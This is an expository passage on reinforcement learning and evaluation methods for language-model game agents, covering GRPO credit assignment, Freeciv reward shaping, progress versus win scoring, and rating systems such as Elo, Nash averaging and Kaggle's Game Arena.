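A program can also use feedback to change a model's choices without putting it in the context or training the model. *Just-In-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this with returns from earlier games. Sun, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Actions Should EARN Their Credit*, developed the idea further for text adventures. The model suggests several actions and says how confident it is in each. The program then calculates

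new probability ∝ old probability × exp(β × credit)

where the credit depends on how the action turned out in earlier episodes and β sets the strength of the adjustment. Suppose the model gives two actions probabilities of 60% and 40%, their credits are −1 and +1, and β is 0.5. The new probabilities are about 36% and 64%.

The program calculates credit in two ways. One gives every action credit for score increases that came later in the same episode. The other uses only the best of several episodes and gives the most credit to actions that led to a new high score. Sun and colleagues switched off each method in turn and had a Gemma model with 31 billion parameters play 30 episodes of 30 steps. The table shows the model's average score in the last four episodes.

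| Credit used | ZTUU | Zork III |
|---|---|---|
| Both kinds | 20.8 | 4.0 |
| Only from the best episodes | 16.5 | 5.0 |
| Only from every episode | 12.0 | 3.0 |

Credit from every episode helped in one game and hurt in the other, though a single point in Zork III is weak evidence. The credit may have hurt because an agent stuck at the same score keeps getting credit for the actions that took it there. Sun and colleagues reduce the credit for repeating a score but don't remove it.

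Training can also teach a model to use feedback in its context. *From Player to Master* (2026) reports that even strong models didn't improve consistently over repeated games when fixed procedures managed their memory. Training a separate model to write the memory helped the player, even though the player's own weights didn't change. In *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning* (2025), a model trained with up to five attempts at each reasoning problem had peak performance more than 8% higher when the prompts included explicit feedback.

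### Comparing a group of games

For training on the result itself, a common method is *group relative policy optimisation*, or GRPO, which Shao, Wang and colleagues introduced for mathematics in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Applied to a game, it works like this:

1. The model plays the same starting position several times, say eight. Its choices are partly random, so the games differ.
2. Each game gets a reward, such as 1 for a win and 0 for a loss.
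3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each game's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the game's *advantage*.
4. Every token (a word or part of a word) that the model wrote during a game gets that game's advantage. The algorithm makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely, within a limit on how far one update can go.

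If the model wins two of the eight games, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each win has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about 1.7, and each loss has an advantage of about −0.6.

If the model loses all eight games or wins all eight, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from them. If it wins each game with probability p, the chance of this is p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸. That is under 1% for a model that wins half its games, 43% for one that wins a tenth, and 92% for one that wins a hundredth.

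Even a model that starts well can run into this problem. *RAGEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained language models on simple games such as the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. As training went on, the rewards within a group could become nearly identical, and performance then collapsed. Keeping the starting positions with the most varied results made training more stable.

A model can learn from a graded score even when it loses every game, as long as some losses score higher than others. But dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the scores. If seven games end with the same score and the eighth is higher, the eighth has an advantage of about 2.6 whether it is ahead by one point or a thousand, so one extra point gained by luck can change the model as much as a brilliant game.

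The shared advantage also makes credit assignment hard. If a game lasts 200 turns and the model writes 100 tokens per turn, all 20,000 tokens get the same advantage. If the model blunders but still wins, training makes the blunder more likely, just like the move that won the game. If only one of the 200 turns affects the result, the effects on the other 199 cancel out over many games, but any single update is mostly noise.

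### Credit for each turn

Feng, Xue and colleagues proposed one remedy in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization* (2025). Their algorithm finds situations that occur in several games of the same group and compares what followed each choice there. If the player enters the same room in three games, and only the game in which it took the key went well, the algorithm credits taking the key. Exact situations seldom recur in long games, so *Proximity-Based Multi-Turn Optimization* (2026) also compares similar situations and gives more weight to closer matches. It also strengthens the update for a success in a group of games that mostly failed.

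Other methods estimate the value of each turn. *VETTA* (2026) trains a small network to estimate a value for each response and for each token. The response's value determines its credit, and the token values divide that credit among its tokens. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, describes Turn-PPO, which treats a whole response as a single action, and SWEET-RL, whose value network has information that the player lacks. Some methods use another language model to grade each turn, which works only if that model can tell good moves from bad ones.

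### Three rewards in Freeciv

In *Rome Wasn't Built in One Turn*, Liu, Che and colleagues (2026) compared early and late rewards in a long game. They trained Qwen3-8B to get a high score after 120 turns of Freeciv, a free strategy game modelled on Civilization in which players build cities, develop technologies and fight each other. The game shows a running score.

The running score is often misleading, because a player who invests in the future may fall behind for a while. In 26% of the pairs of Freeciv positions that the researchers compared, the position with the higher score led to the worse final result. They call this a *scoreboard trap*. Across eight strategy games, the share of such pairs ranged from 8% to 68%.

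To get a better early reward, the researchers trained a second language model as a judge. They saved positions, had the game's built-in computer players finish each one several times, and trained the judge to predict which of two positions would end with the higher score. It chose correctly in 77.5% of scoreboard traps it hadn't seen before. Five leading models without this training chose correctly in 26% to 34%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

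The researchers converted the judge's comparisons into an estimate Φ of the final score, which works as a potential. The advantage of a move at step t is

A = Σ λᵏ⁻ᵗ [Φ(sₖ₊₁) − Φ(sₖ)] + λᵀ⁻ᵗ [R − Φ(s_T)]

where the sum runs over the steps k from t to the end, R is the real final score and T is the last step. If λ is 1, the changes in Φ cancel out, leaving R − Φ(sₜ), so the real score decides whether the move was good. Liu and colleagues set λ to 0.9. Fifty steps before the end, the correction from the real score then has a weight of only 0.5%, and the move's advantage depends almost entirely on the judge.

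Training began with the last 20 turns of the game and moved on to the last 40, the last 80 and finally the whole game. The table shows how many points the final score rose during each phase, averaged over three training runs.

| Turns left at the start | Final score only | Running score | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.5 | 2.7 | 0.6 |
| 40 | 7.1 | 3.7 | 3.6 |
| 80 | 5.0 | 0.8 | 8.9 |
| 120 | 2.9 | 4.9 | 2.8 |

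The judge helped most with 80 turns left, when scoreboard traps were still common and it could already recognise good positions. It was much less useful at the beginning. Between turns 10 and 29, its estimates correlated at only about 0.1 with the final score, compared with about 0.35 for the running score. To cover the whole game, the researchers then started with another reward and switched gradually to the judge around turn 35. This gained 5.2 points whether the first reward was the running score or the final score. Starting with the judge and switching to the final score gained only 1.8 points.

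These gains don't isolate the effect of timing. Each agent began a phase from where training on the same kind of reward had left it, so a large gain may partly be catching up from a weaker start. The algorithm also calculated advantages differently for the final score, by comparing games within a group as GRPO does.

After all four phases, the differences between the kinds of feedback were small. The untrained model averaged 7.4 points. Training on the final score alone raised the average to 23.2, on the running score to 23.3, and on the better of the two combinations to 23.4. The judge produced the largest gain in one phase, but training on it alone ended with the weakest agent, which averaged 21.3 points and was knocked out in 9.7% of games, about twice as often as the others in this comparison.

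Dense rewards did better in *Tev* (2026), which trained language models on long computer tasks instead of games. On the same tasks and with the same model, rewarding progress raised the success rate by 0.04 over rewarding only at the end, and the advantage was larger for a model with 27 billion weights than for one with 9 billion. Dense rewards may have helped because the software that created these tasks has the correct solution and can check progress against it. Points in Freeciv are a less reliable measure of progress, since a player can gain them now and be worse off later.

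### Language models that play themselves

GRPO trains a language model on differences in reward within a group of games, so a group in which every game has the same result gives no training signal. Such groups are rare in self-play because the model wins about half its games. Liu, Yu and colleagues used self-play in *SPIRAL* (2025) to train a model on simple zero-sum games, including tic-tac-toe and a tiny version of poker. They report that the model also got better at reasoning outside the games.

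Their algorithm keeps a separate average reward for each side, because one side may have a better chance of winning. In tic-tac-toe between weak players, for example, the first player wins more often. With a single average, the algorithm would reinforce ordinary moves by the first player and discourage equally good moves by the second.

Training a model on games without an opponent can also improve it at other tasks. *lmgame-Bench* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on Sokoban and Tetris, which the model plays alone, improved results in other games, planning puzzles and an online shopping task. The gains outside the games in *SPIRAL* may therefore come partly from practice at working through a problem over many turns, not only from competition.

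## Should a result be reported as a win or as a degree of progress?

GRPO gets no training signal from a group of games that all earn the same reward. Similarly, an evaluator who counts only wins learns little about an agent that rarely wins.

### Floors and ceilings

Suppose one agent succeeds at a task 1% of the time and another 3% of the time. If each of them tries 50 times, the chance that neither succeeds even once is

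0.99⁵⁰ × 0.97⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605 × 0.218 ≈ 0.13

About 13% of such tests end with two zeros, although one agent is three times as good as the other. In about 38% of tests, including these, the weaker agent matches the stronger one or beats it by luck. This is a *floor effect*, in which scores bunch up at the bottom of the scale and the measure can't separate the agents.

A score of zero is also weak evidence that an agent can't do the task. An agent that succeeds 6% of the time has about a 5% chance of failing 50 times in a row.

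By the earlier formula for comparing two win rates, an evaluator needs about 760 tries per agent for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 1% and 3%. That is a lot of computation if each try takes a language model hundreds of moves. Suppose the evaluator instead measures progress, and the weaker agent completes 30% of the task on average and the stronger one 40%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across single tries. Then about 63 tries per agent give the same chance of detecting the difference.

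The same thing happens at the top of the scale, where it is called a *ceiling effect*. Two agents that succeed 97% and 99% of the time will both score 50 out of 50 in about 13% of tests. *Orak* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 language models on 12 video games. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro both won all their StarCraft II matches against the game's built-in opponents, so those results can't show which of the two is better at the game.

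Scores on a graded measure can also bunch near the top. In the game Darkest Dungeon, 10 of the 15 models scored between 81 and 94 out of 100. GPT-5 scored 92.9, and Qwen 2.5 7B, a far smaller model, scored 88.8. In Pokémon Red, GPT-5 scored 88.9 and Qwen 2.5 7B scored 0.

### How far towards the target?

Ouyang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *GameWorld*, report both kinds of result for 34 browser games. Each of their 170 tasks has a numerical target, and their software checks it by reading the game's internal variables, so nobody has to judge the outcome from the screen. An agent gets 100 actions. It succeeds if it reaches the target, and its progress is

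progress = (best score reached − starting score) / (target − starting score)

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1. Say a task starts at 10 points and has a target of 50. An agent climbs to 34 points, loses its last life, starts again, and has 18 points when its actions run out. Its progress is (34 − 10) / (50 − 10), or 60%, and it has not succeeded.

In the April 2026 results, 18 agents succeeded at between 12.4% and 21.2% of the tasks and averaged between 30.6% and 41.9% progress. The agents came from 13 models, some of which played with two kinds of controls. A person who had never seen the games succeeded at 55.3% and averaged 64.1% progress. The floor is easiest to see in the four simulation games, where seven agents completed none of the 20 tasks but made between 1.7% and 10% progress.

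Progress appears to separate agents better than success does, even allowing for how much each measure varies by luck. Ouyang and colleagues ran the whole benchmark ten times with two Qwen models under both kinds of controls. The standard deviation across runs averaged about 1.2 points for success and 0.9 for progress. The 18 agents' success rates therefore span about 8 standard deviations, compared with about 13 for progress. This comparison is rough because both of the repeated models were among the weaker ones.

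The two measures can also rank models differently. Under both kinds of controls, the larger Qwen model completed slightly more tasks than the smaller one but made slightly less progress. With mouse and keyboard, for example, the larger model completed 13.8% of tasks and the smaller 12.7%, while their progress was 30.4% and 30.9%. These gaps are small, and the gaps in progress could be due to chance.

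Many games have no single number that rises steadily towards the goal, so evaluators often use checkpoints. *TEXTQUESTS* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) does this for 25 text adventures that Infocom published in the 1980s. The games award points, but the researchers consider these a poor guide to how close a player is to finishing, because the designers often used them to reward exploration or encourage replay. One of the games, *The Witness*, can end in as many as 30 ways. Instead of using the games' points, the researchers marked the puzzles and events a player must get through to finish, and scored each agent by the largest share of these checkpoints it had reached at any time.

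Twenty-two models from 2025 and earlier played 25 games, with up to 500 moves per game. Without hints, no model finished any game, so all 22 would score zero if only wins counted. Their scores for checkpoints reached ranged from 4.8% for Llama 4 Scout to 37.8% for GPT-5. With the official hint booklets, GPT-5 reached 70% of the checkpoints and finished 5 of the 25 games.

### Who sets the checkpoints?

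To report a result as progress, someone has to decide which events count. For *FlashAdventure* (2025), a set of 34 short adventure games, three of the researchers read the walkthroughs and kept only the milestones they all agreed on. They report that this took 10 to 15 minutes per game. Twenty-seven of the games have between 4 and 12 milestones each, so one milestone is worth 25 percentage points in some games and about 8 in others. The other seven games, which are simulations, use the game's own score.

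The score also depends on how milestones are counted. A separate AI agent opens each finished game and checks the milestones, and its verdicts matched those of human judges in 94% of 300 cases. For many of the games, the agent goes through the list in order and stops at the first milestone the player hasn't reached. A player who has reached the first, third, fourth and fifth of six milestones therefore scores 1/6 despite reaching four. This rule makes sense if the later milestones depend on the earlier ones, but otherwise the player loses credit only because of the order of the list.

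Checkpoints are seldom equally hard to reach. Park and colleagues divide the opening of Pokémon Red into 12 events worth 8.3 points each, from leaving the player's house to beating the first gym leader. Eight of the 15 models scored zero because they never left the house. One of them was o3-mini, which did well in several of the other games but here kept walking down, apparently because it had assumed that the exit was there. A progress score can't distinguish between models that fail to reach the first checkpoint, so adding a few earlier ones might have shown differences among these eight.

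An evaluator can give harder steps more weight. For the courtroom game Ace Attorney, Park and colleagues score four parts, weighted 1, 4, 2 and 3 by difficulty and number of steps. An agent that passes only the part with weight 4 gets 40% of the credit for accuracy. Accuracy makes up 70% of the total score and speed the other 30%. These numbers are reasonable, but other people might have chosen different ones.

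BALROG (Paglieri et al., 2025) tests language models on six games. For NetHack, it uses records of human games to estimate how often players who reached a given dungeon level, or a given experience level, went on to win. An agent's progress is the higher of the two estimates. These estimates replace the game's own score, which overstates the progress of agents that stay near the top of the dungeon.

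This is close to a value function, since it estimates the chance of winning from a given point, and nobody has to guess how much the fifth dungeon level is worth compared with the tenth. But the estimates describe human players, who usually go deeper only once their characters can survive there. An agent that runs straight down the stairs with a weak character gets the same credit for reaching the tenth level, though it will probably die soon afterwards. Few people who reach the early levels ever win, so early progress also adds very little to the score, and weak agents' scores will again cluster near zero.

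### The best moment or the final position?

In the example with the target of 50 points, the agent got 60% because its best score was 34. If only its final score of 18 had counted, it would have got 20%.

Ouyang and colleagues score a run by its best moment so that one early mistake doesn't wipe out an otherwise good run. A further reason applies to the Infocom games, where the software saves every position and an agent can return to any of them with a single command. An agent that gets stuck or dies therefore loses only some moves.

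The drawback of a peak score is that the best of several attempts is usually better than a typical one. Suppose an agent reaches 60% of the target in three attempts out of ten and 20% in the rest. Its average is 32% per attempt. If it makes three attempts and only the best one counts, its average rises to about 46%, although it plays no better. When the number of actions is fixed, an agent that loses quickly also gets more attempts than one that plays carefully. Readers therefore need to know how many attempts a peak score covers in order to interpret it.

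*FlashAdventure* scores what the agent has achieved when play stops. Final scoring suits games in which a player can ruin earlier work, such as a game where a farm or shop does well for a year and then goes bankrupt. In an adventure game, a solved puzzle normally stays solved, so final scoring will mostly give the same result as scoring the most progress the agent reached at any point.

### What does a score of 100 mean?

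In *The World Won't Wait*, which tests models on games that keep running while they think, Pan and colleagues give two reasons for scoring progress. Some of their games have no end to reach, and in the others success is so rare that a win count couldn't show partial progress. Their formula is

score = 100 × min(best result / reference target, 1)

with a different target for each of the six types of game. In Tetris it is 260 cleared lines, in Snake 85 pieces of food, and in the Flappy Bird type of game 25 pipes. A score of 100 means that the agent reached the target, which need not be a win.

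Pan and colleagues warn that a shared scale doesn't make the games equally difficult. Before receiving any instructions from the stronger model, the fast model Jev averaged 17.7 on that scale in Tetris, or about 46 lines, and 7.1 in the bird game, or fewer than two pipes.

The choice of targets can even change how models rank. Two other fast models, StartLux 27B and Clef 27B, averaged 16.6 and 16.3 over the six types. StartLux scored much higher at Tetris, with 33.1 against 5.4. Assuming no run reached the 260-line Tetris target, raising it to 300 would have changed the averages to about 15.9 and 16.2, putting Clef ahead. The two models are so close that neither order means much, but a table of averages would show one above the other without showing that the order depends on the target chosen for Tetris.

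The table shows what the scores discussed so far have in common and where they differ.

| Games | What counts | When | A score of 100 means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 browser games | Distance to a numerical target | Best moment | The agent reached the target |
| Infocom text adventures | Checkpoints | Best moment | The agent passed every checkpoint |
| Flash adventures | Milestones, or the game's score | End of play | Every milestone, or the highest possible score |
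| Games on a live clock | Points, distance or survival | Best moment | The agent reached a reference target |

A player can reach every milestone without finishing the game. When people played the Flash adventures with no step limit, they reached 100% of the milestones but finished only 97% of the games.

### Mixing wins with other things

Some evaluators put the win and the degree of success into one number. For Darkest Dungeon, where four heroes fight their way through a dungeon and build up stress as they go, Park and colleagues use

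score = 40 × (fights won / all fights) + 30 × (heroes alive / 4) + 30 × (1 − total stress / 800)

but the second and third terms count only if the party wins every fight. A hero who dies counts as having the maximum stress of 200.

A party that wins all eight fights, loses one hero, and ends with 40 stress on each survivor has a total stress of 3 × 40 + 200 = 320, so it scores 40 + 22.5 + 18 = 80.5. If it had lost the last fight, it would have scored 40 × 7/8 = 35. A party that clears the dungeon with at least one survivor always outscores one that fails, because it scores at least 47.5 and a failure scores less than 40. The score also ranks failed parties by how many fights they won, and successful ones by their survivors and stress. A perfect 100 would require four heroes with no stress, which may be impossible in practice. This could partly explain why the best models' scores cluster just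 below 94.

Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *GVGAI-LLM*, use a plain average. They had language models play games from GVGAI, the collection that includes Frogs, and calculated an overall score from four measures with equal weights:

- the share of actions that changed something in the game
- the number of steps, turned round so that fewer is better
- the points, on a scale from the lowest to the highest total in any run
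- the share of games won

GPT-4o-mini played 118 games, won 10.3% of the time and got an overall score of 0.28 out of 1. In the game Brainman it never won but scored 0.45, while in Bait it won 12.5% of the time and scored 0.13. It is hard to see how it played Brainman better. Most of its actions there had some effect, whereas in Bait fewer than one in ten did. The score may also reward dying early, since an agent that does so uses few steps.

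The third measure depends on which other agents have played. If the totals so far range from 0 to 20 points, an agent with 10 points gets 50%. If a new agent then scores 100, the first agent drops to 10% without having played again.

Li and colleagues defend the equal weights. The other weights they tried did not consistently make the rankings more stable, and the four measures overlap only partly, with correlations of at most 0.62. They also report the win rates separately, so a reader can ignore the average. But a reader who sees only the 0.28 can't tell whether the agent wins a quarter of its games or moves around purposefully and always loses.

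### Did it play as efficiently as a person?

Progress scores can't separate two agents that both finish a game. One way to separate them is to count how many actions each took. ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, scores AI systems by how many levels they complete and how many actions they take compared with people, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*. Only commands that affect the game count as actions, so reasoning between moves doesn't lower a system's score, however long it takes. However, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* shows the cost of each task next to the performance.

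Under the rules at the launch in March 2026, the human baseline for each game was the second-best of ten people who were playing it for the first time, according to the news site The Decoder. The scoring also squared the efficiency:

level score = (baseline's actions / AI's actions)²

If the baseline player needed 20 actions and the AI needs 40, the AI gets 25% for that level. A system that completed every level with four times as many actions as the baseline would get about 6%. All the leading models scored below 1% at launch. Those scores are very low, but the scale is harsh by design, and they don't mean that the models completed fewer than 1% of the levels.

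A score of 100% is also more than an ordinary person would get. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for ten players on one game, wa30. Five completed all nine levels, and the others completed between five and eight. If only wins count, half the players failed, but the ten completed 89% of the levels on average. The same page announces updates to the scoring, so newer scores may not follow the same rules as those from March 2026.

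### Is sudden improvement a mirage?

The best-known argument for partial credit comes from Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). They argue that many of the sudden jumps in ability reported as language models get larger come from how researchers measure the ability. In these reports, small models score close to zero on a task, and then the score shoots up at a certain size. In arithmetic, for example, an answer usually counts only if every digit is right. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave credit for nearly right answers, the same models improved smoothly with size. When they used many more test problems, they found that even the small models did better than chance.

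A game might have ten checkpoints in a row and end at the first failure. If an agent has the same chance p of passing each checkpoint, it finishes the game with probability p¹⁰. The average share of checkpoints it passes is (p + p² + … + p¹⁰) / 10.

| Chance of passing each checkpoint | Games finished | Average share of checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 10% |
| 70% | 2.8% | 23% |
| 80% | 11% | 36% |
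| 90% | 35% | 59% |
| 95% | 60% | 76% |
| 99% | 90% | 95% |

When an agent's chance of passing each checkpoint rises from 50% to 70%, the average share of checkpoints it passes more than doubles, but an evaluator who counts only wins still has about a one-in-four chance of seeing none in 50 games. Later gains, from 80% to 90% to 95%, then look like a breakthrough to that evaluator, although the agent's skill has grown steadily.

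The argument for progress scores is that they show improvement while there is still time to act on it. A developer who sees only zeros can't tell whether last month's change helped or which puzzle the agent gets stuck on. Someone trying to predict when models will finish the Infocom games can do little with 22 zeros, but progress scores at least show which models are closer.

A win count can also reflect the time limit more than the player's skill. In the Flash adventures, people needed 1,142 steps on average. With a limit of 1,000 steps, they finished only 51% of the games but reached 79% of the milestones.

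One argument for counting only wins is that the person who wants a task done needs all of it done. A sum with one wrong digit is wrong, and a player who is still locked in the room at the end of an escape game has failed. In Sort the Court, one of the Flash games, an agent got 95.5% of the possible score but had a success rate of zero. Someone who had asked it to finish the game would have had to find out what was missing and then do it themselves. Wins are also harder to dispute, because scoring them requires no weights or reference targets and an agent can't raise its win rate by collecting the easy checkpoints.

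Progress scores can mislead forecasters too. The table assumes that all ten checkpoints are equally hard and that the agent gets better at all of them together. But an agent might always pass the first nine and never the tenth, because the tenth needs a kind of planning it doesn't have. Its progress would be 90% and its success rate zero, and both might stay that way for a long time. Another agent with 59% progress, whose only problem is occasional carelessness, may already be finishing a third of its games. A forecaster can't identify which kind of agent it is from the average share of checkpoints passed, so the results for each checkpoint are more useful.

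The two sides are partly talking about different things, skill and usefulness. Schaeffer and colleagues are right that a sudden jump in wins doesn't prove a sudden jump in skill, but the jump in usefulness can still be real. An agent that finishes 60% of its games may be worth having, while one that finishes 3% probably isn't, even if skill grew smoothly in between.

Pass/fail tasks can also produce a graded result if there are many of them, ranging from easy to hard. In Minecraft, Park and colleagues asked the models to make eight items, starting with a crafting table, and gave 100 points for each success and zero for each failure. Three models averaged 75, which is easy to interpret because they made the first six items, up to a diamond pickaxe, and failed at an enchanting table and a portal. This method avoids having to decide how much credit an unfinished item deserves. However, it needs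 tasks that are easy enough for the weakest agents, and eight of the 15 models scored zero because they couldn't make even the crafting table.

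## Can results against opponents be compared across time and between studies?

A diamond pickaxe in Minecraft is the same target for every model, so researchers can compare this year's results with last year's. In a game against opponents, the difficulty depends on who they are. A chess program that wins 60% of its games may have played beginners or grandmasters.

Volz and Naujoks list three ways to combine many results into one number:

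- **Absolute performance:** the average or median score, or the win rate against a set of opponents that never changes.
- **Ranks:** points for the agent's place in each test. The GVGAI competition uses the Formula 1 system, in which first place earns 25 points, second 18 and third 15.
- **Relative performance:** results against a changing field, as win rates, league points or a rating such as Elo.

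They recommend absolute measures for benchmarks because researchers can then compare algorithms from separate studies without running new matches. Tournament results are hard to interpret outside the tournament, and adding another algorithm later is difficult.

Rank points have the advantage of giving every game equal weight, so a game with very large scores can't dominate the total. But an agent's points also depend on which other agents enter. Suppose agents A and B play five games, and agent C joins later.

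| Agent | Score in each of games 1–3 | Score in each of games 4–5 | Average score | Rank points before C joins | Rank points after C joins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 50 | 68 | 111 | 90 |
| B | 70 | 60 | 66 | 104 | 95 |
| C | 90 | 40 | 70 | – | 105 |

C pushes A from first to second in three games, so A loses 21 points. C also pushes B from second to third in those games, but B loses only 9 points. B is now ahead of A, although neither has played again. Their average scores haven't changed, and A's is still higher.

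### A fixed set of opponents

StarSkirmish gives language models an hour to write a program that plays StarCraft. Its scoring changed from a relative measure to an absolute one in 2026. In the first version, *StarSkirmish Bench*, McPheeters (2026) had 62 programs play each other and fitted Elo ratings to all the results. Less than three weeks later, *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026) replaced the ratings with win rates against 13 fixed opponents, ten of them competitive programs written by people. Each new program plays each opponent 18 times. McPheeters can therefore score a new model without replaying other programs' games, and the standard stays the same for later models.

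This works only while everything else stays the same too. Claude Opus 5.5 tied with GPT-6 Astra for first place in the first version and was in a three-way tie for third in the second. But McPheeters had also changed the opponents, the software the models worked in and their reasoning effort setting, so the two results don't show that Opus 5.5 fell behind.

Agents can also specialise in beating a fixed set of opponents. Models in StarSkirmish can practise against all 13 opponents, and the best predictor of a model's score was how often it practised against the seven strongest. Practising against strong players is sensible, but a program tuned to beat these 13 might do worse against a new opponent. In Diplomacy, BRBot beat weak opponents by more than SearchBot did, but did worse than SearchBot when they played each other.

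### When A beats B, B beats C and C beats A

Elo gives each player a single rating, which can't represent results in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Suppose three programs play rock-paper-scissors, and one always plays rock, one paper, and one scissors. If each pair plays the same number of games, every program wins half of its games, so all three get equal ratings. The ratings then imply that each side has a 50% chance of winning any match, although the winner is certain.

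Now someone enters a second copy of Paper. Scissors beats both copies and loses only to Rock, while Rock loses to both copies and beats only Scissors. The best-fitting Elo ratings put Scissors about 92 points above Paper and 183 above Rock. Under these ratings, Scissors should win 74% of its games against Rock, but it loses all of them. The owner of Scissors could raise its rating further by entering more copies of Paper.

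*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) describes this problem with copies and also examines a real cycle among Go programs. The cycle involved two versions of AlphaGo, one using its value network and one using its policy network (which proposes moves), and an older program called Zen. The table shows how often the first program in each pair beat the second.

| Pair | Actual | Elo's prediction | Multidimensional Elo's prediction |
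|---|---|---|---|
| Value version against policy version | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| Policy version against Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen against value version | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo picked the wrong favourite in two of the three pairs. *Multidimensional Elo*, which Balduzzi and colleagues proposed as a remedy, gives each player two extra numbers, a and b, besides the rating r. The chance that player 1 beats player 2 then depends on

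r₁ − r₂ + a₁b₂ − b₁a₂

instead of on r₁ − r₂ alone. The extra terms can represent a cycle. If Rock, Paper and Scissors have equal ratings, and their pairs of extra numbers mark three evenly spaced points on a circle, each program can have the same advantage over the one it beats. More extra numbers can represent more complicated cycles, but they no longer give a simple ranking.

Their other proposal, *Nash averaging*, prevents copies of an agent from changing the ratings. It finds a mixture of agents that no other mixture can beat on average, and rates each agent by its results against that mixture. In rock-paper-scissors, the mixture is one third of each program. If a second Paper enters, the two copies share Paper's third, and all the ratings stay equal. If one agent beats all the others, the mixture consists of that agent alone.

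Balduzzi and colleagues applied Nash averaging to published results for 20 agents on 54 Atari games, with human players as one of the agents. Humans tied for first place, which suggests that the usual average overstated how far the programs of the time had surpassed people, because the set contained many games that suited programs. But a small change in the results can shift the Nash mixture abruptly, and so can adding an agent that is not a copy of an existing one.

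*Game Theoretic Rating in N-player general-sum games with Equilibria* (2022) extended the approach to games with more players, in which several can gain at once. In 2025, *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* introduced ratings for language models that don't change when someone adds copies. Both use an *equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own.

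Another approach, *Soft Condorcet Optimization*, treats each result as a vote and looks for ratings that contradict as few votes as possible. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent comparison in which Elo was reliable but the voting method did better on real Atari data. Voting can't remove a cycle, though. Any ranking of Rock, Paper and Scissors contradicts at least one of the three results, the same paradox the Marquis de Condorcet found in elections in the 18th century.

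A single rating can still be useful where cycles are rare or weak. In human chess, *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) found that cycles are most common among players of intermediate strength and rarer among the best and the worst, a pattern shaped like a spinning top.

### Linking two rating scales

Even without cycles, a rating has no meaning outside the group of players it came from, because only the gaps between ratings affect the predictions. Suppose two studies each set their average player at 1500. Program X gets 1700 in the first study and program Y gets 1600 in the second. Y could still be the stronger program if the players in the second study were much better.

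A shared opponent can link the two scales. If program Z was rated 1650 in the first study and 1350 in the second, X is 50 points above Z and Y is 250 above Z, so Y is probably about 200 points stronger than X. This assumes that the conditions were the same and that the three programs don't form a cycle. If no opponent links the studies, either directly or through a chain of other players, nobody can work out the gap from the ratings.

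The shared opponent, or *anchor*, should also be close in strength to the players it links. An agent that beats the anchor in 99% of games is about 800 points ahead of it, and one that wins 99.9% is about 1,200 ahead. An evaluator needs many hundreds of games to tell those two agents apart, and a few lucky results can change the estimate by hundreds of points.

### Kaggle's Game Arena

Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a platform for data-science competitions, launched Game Arena in 2025 to have language models play each other, starting with chess. In *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, Google promised more than a hundred matches between every pair of models, but Chessdom quotes the organisers as saying that the first chess ranking used at least 40 per pair. In *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, Kelly (2026) announced the addition of poker and Werewolf, a game in which villagers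 discuss who among them might be a werewolf.

By November 2026, Plomecka and colleagues were reporting results for 39 models and ten games, including checkers, bargaining and a word game similar to Codenames. Since 39 models form 741 pairs, playing every pair equally often would have been expensive. The new rules assign more matches to pairs in which it is hard to tell which model is stronger.

In most games, each pair starts with a target of 40 matches, 20 with each model going first. The program fits ratings to the results so far and calculates q, its confidence that the higher-rated model really is stronger. Once q passes 0.95, it keeps only this share of the target:

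1 − ((q − 0.95) / 0.05)³

The share is 78% at a q of 0.98 and 49% at 0.99. Pairs within 40 rating points of each other used about 96% of their allowance, while pairs at least 500 points apart used about 16%. In total, the models played 147,015 matches instead of 384,200. These totals slightly overstate the savings, because in two team games the program counted each match as four results, but the saving in the other eight games was also about 62%.

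Plomecka and colleagues tested the method on an earlier chess tournament in which 18 models had played a complete set of 6,120 games. Using 1,462 of those games, the method put 1.1% of the pairs of models in the wrong order. Spreading the same number of games evenly across all pairs put 2.1% in the wrong order. They have run this test with real games only for chess.

For the overall rating, each match counts as a win, draw or loss, and each of the ten games has the same total weight. The table shows the top five models overall and their ratings in three of the games.

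| Model | Overall | Chess | Checkers | Poker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 424 | 1,648 | 1,375 | Not rated |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 361 | 1,372 | 1,076 | Not rated |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 356 | 1,315 | 1,319 | Not rated |
| GPT-6 Astra | 313 | 1,437 | 1,328 | 439 |
| GPT-5.5 | 284 | 1,245 | 1,119 | 412 |

The columns use different scales. The lowest-rated model in each single game gets 0 (Claude Sonnet 4.5 in chess, Gemini 3.5 Flash in poker). GPT-6 Astra's lower rating in poker (439) than in chess means that it leads the weakest model by less, not that it plays poker worse. Luck narrows the gaps in poker, because weak players win more often there than in chess.

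The same model can have very different ratings on different scales. In the first chess ranking, Chessdom reported an estimated human rating of 1686 for OpenAI's o3. In the 2026 ranking, o3 has 931 points. The second number only measures o3's lead over Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the lower figure doesn't necessarily mean that o3 got worse.

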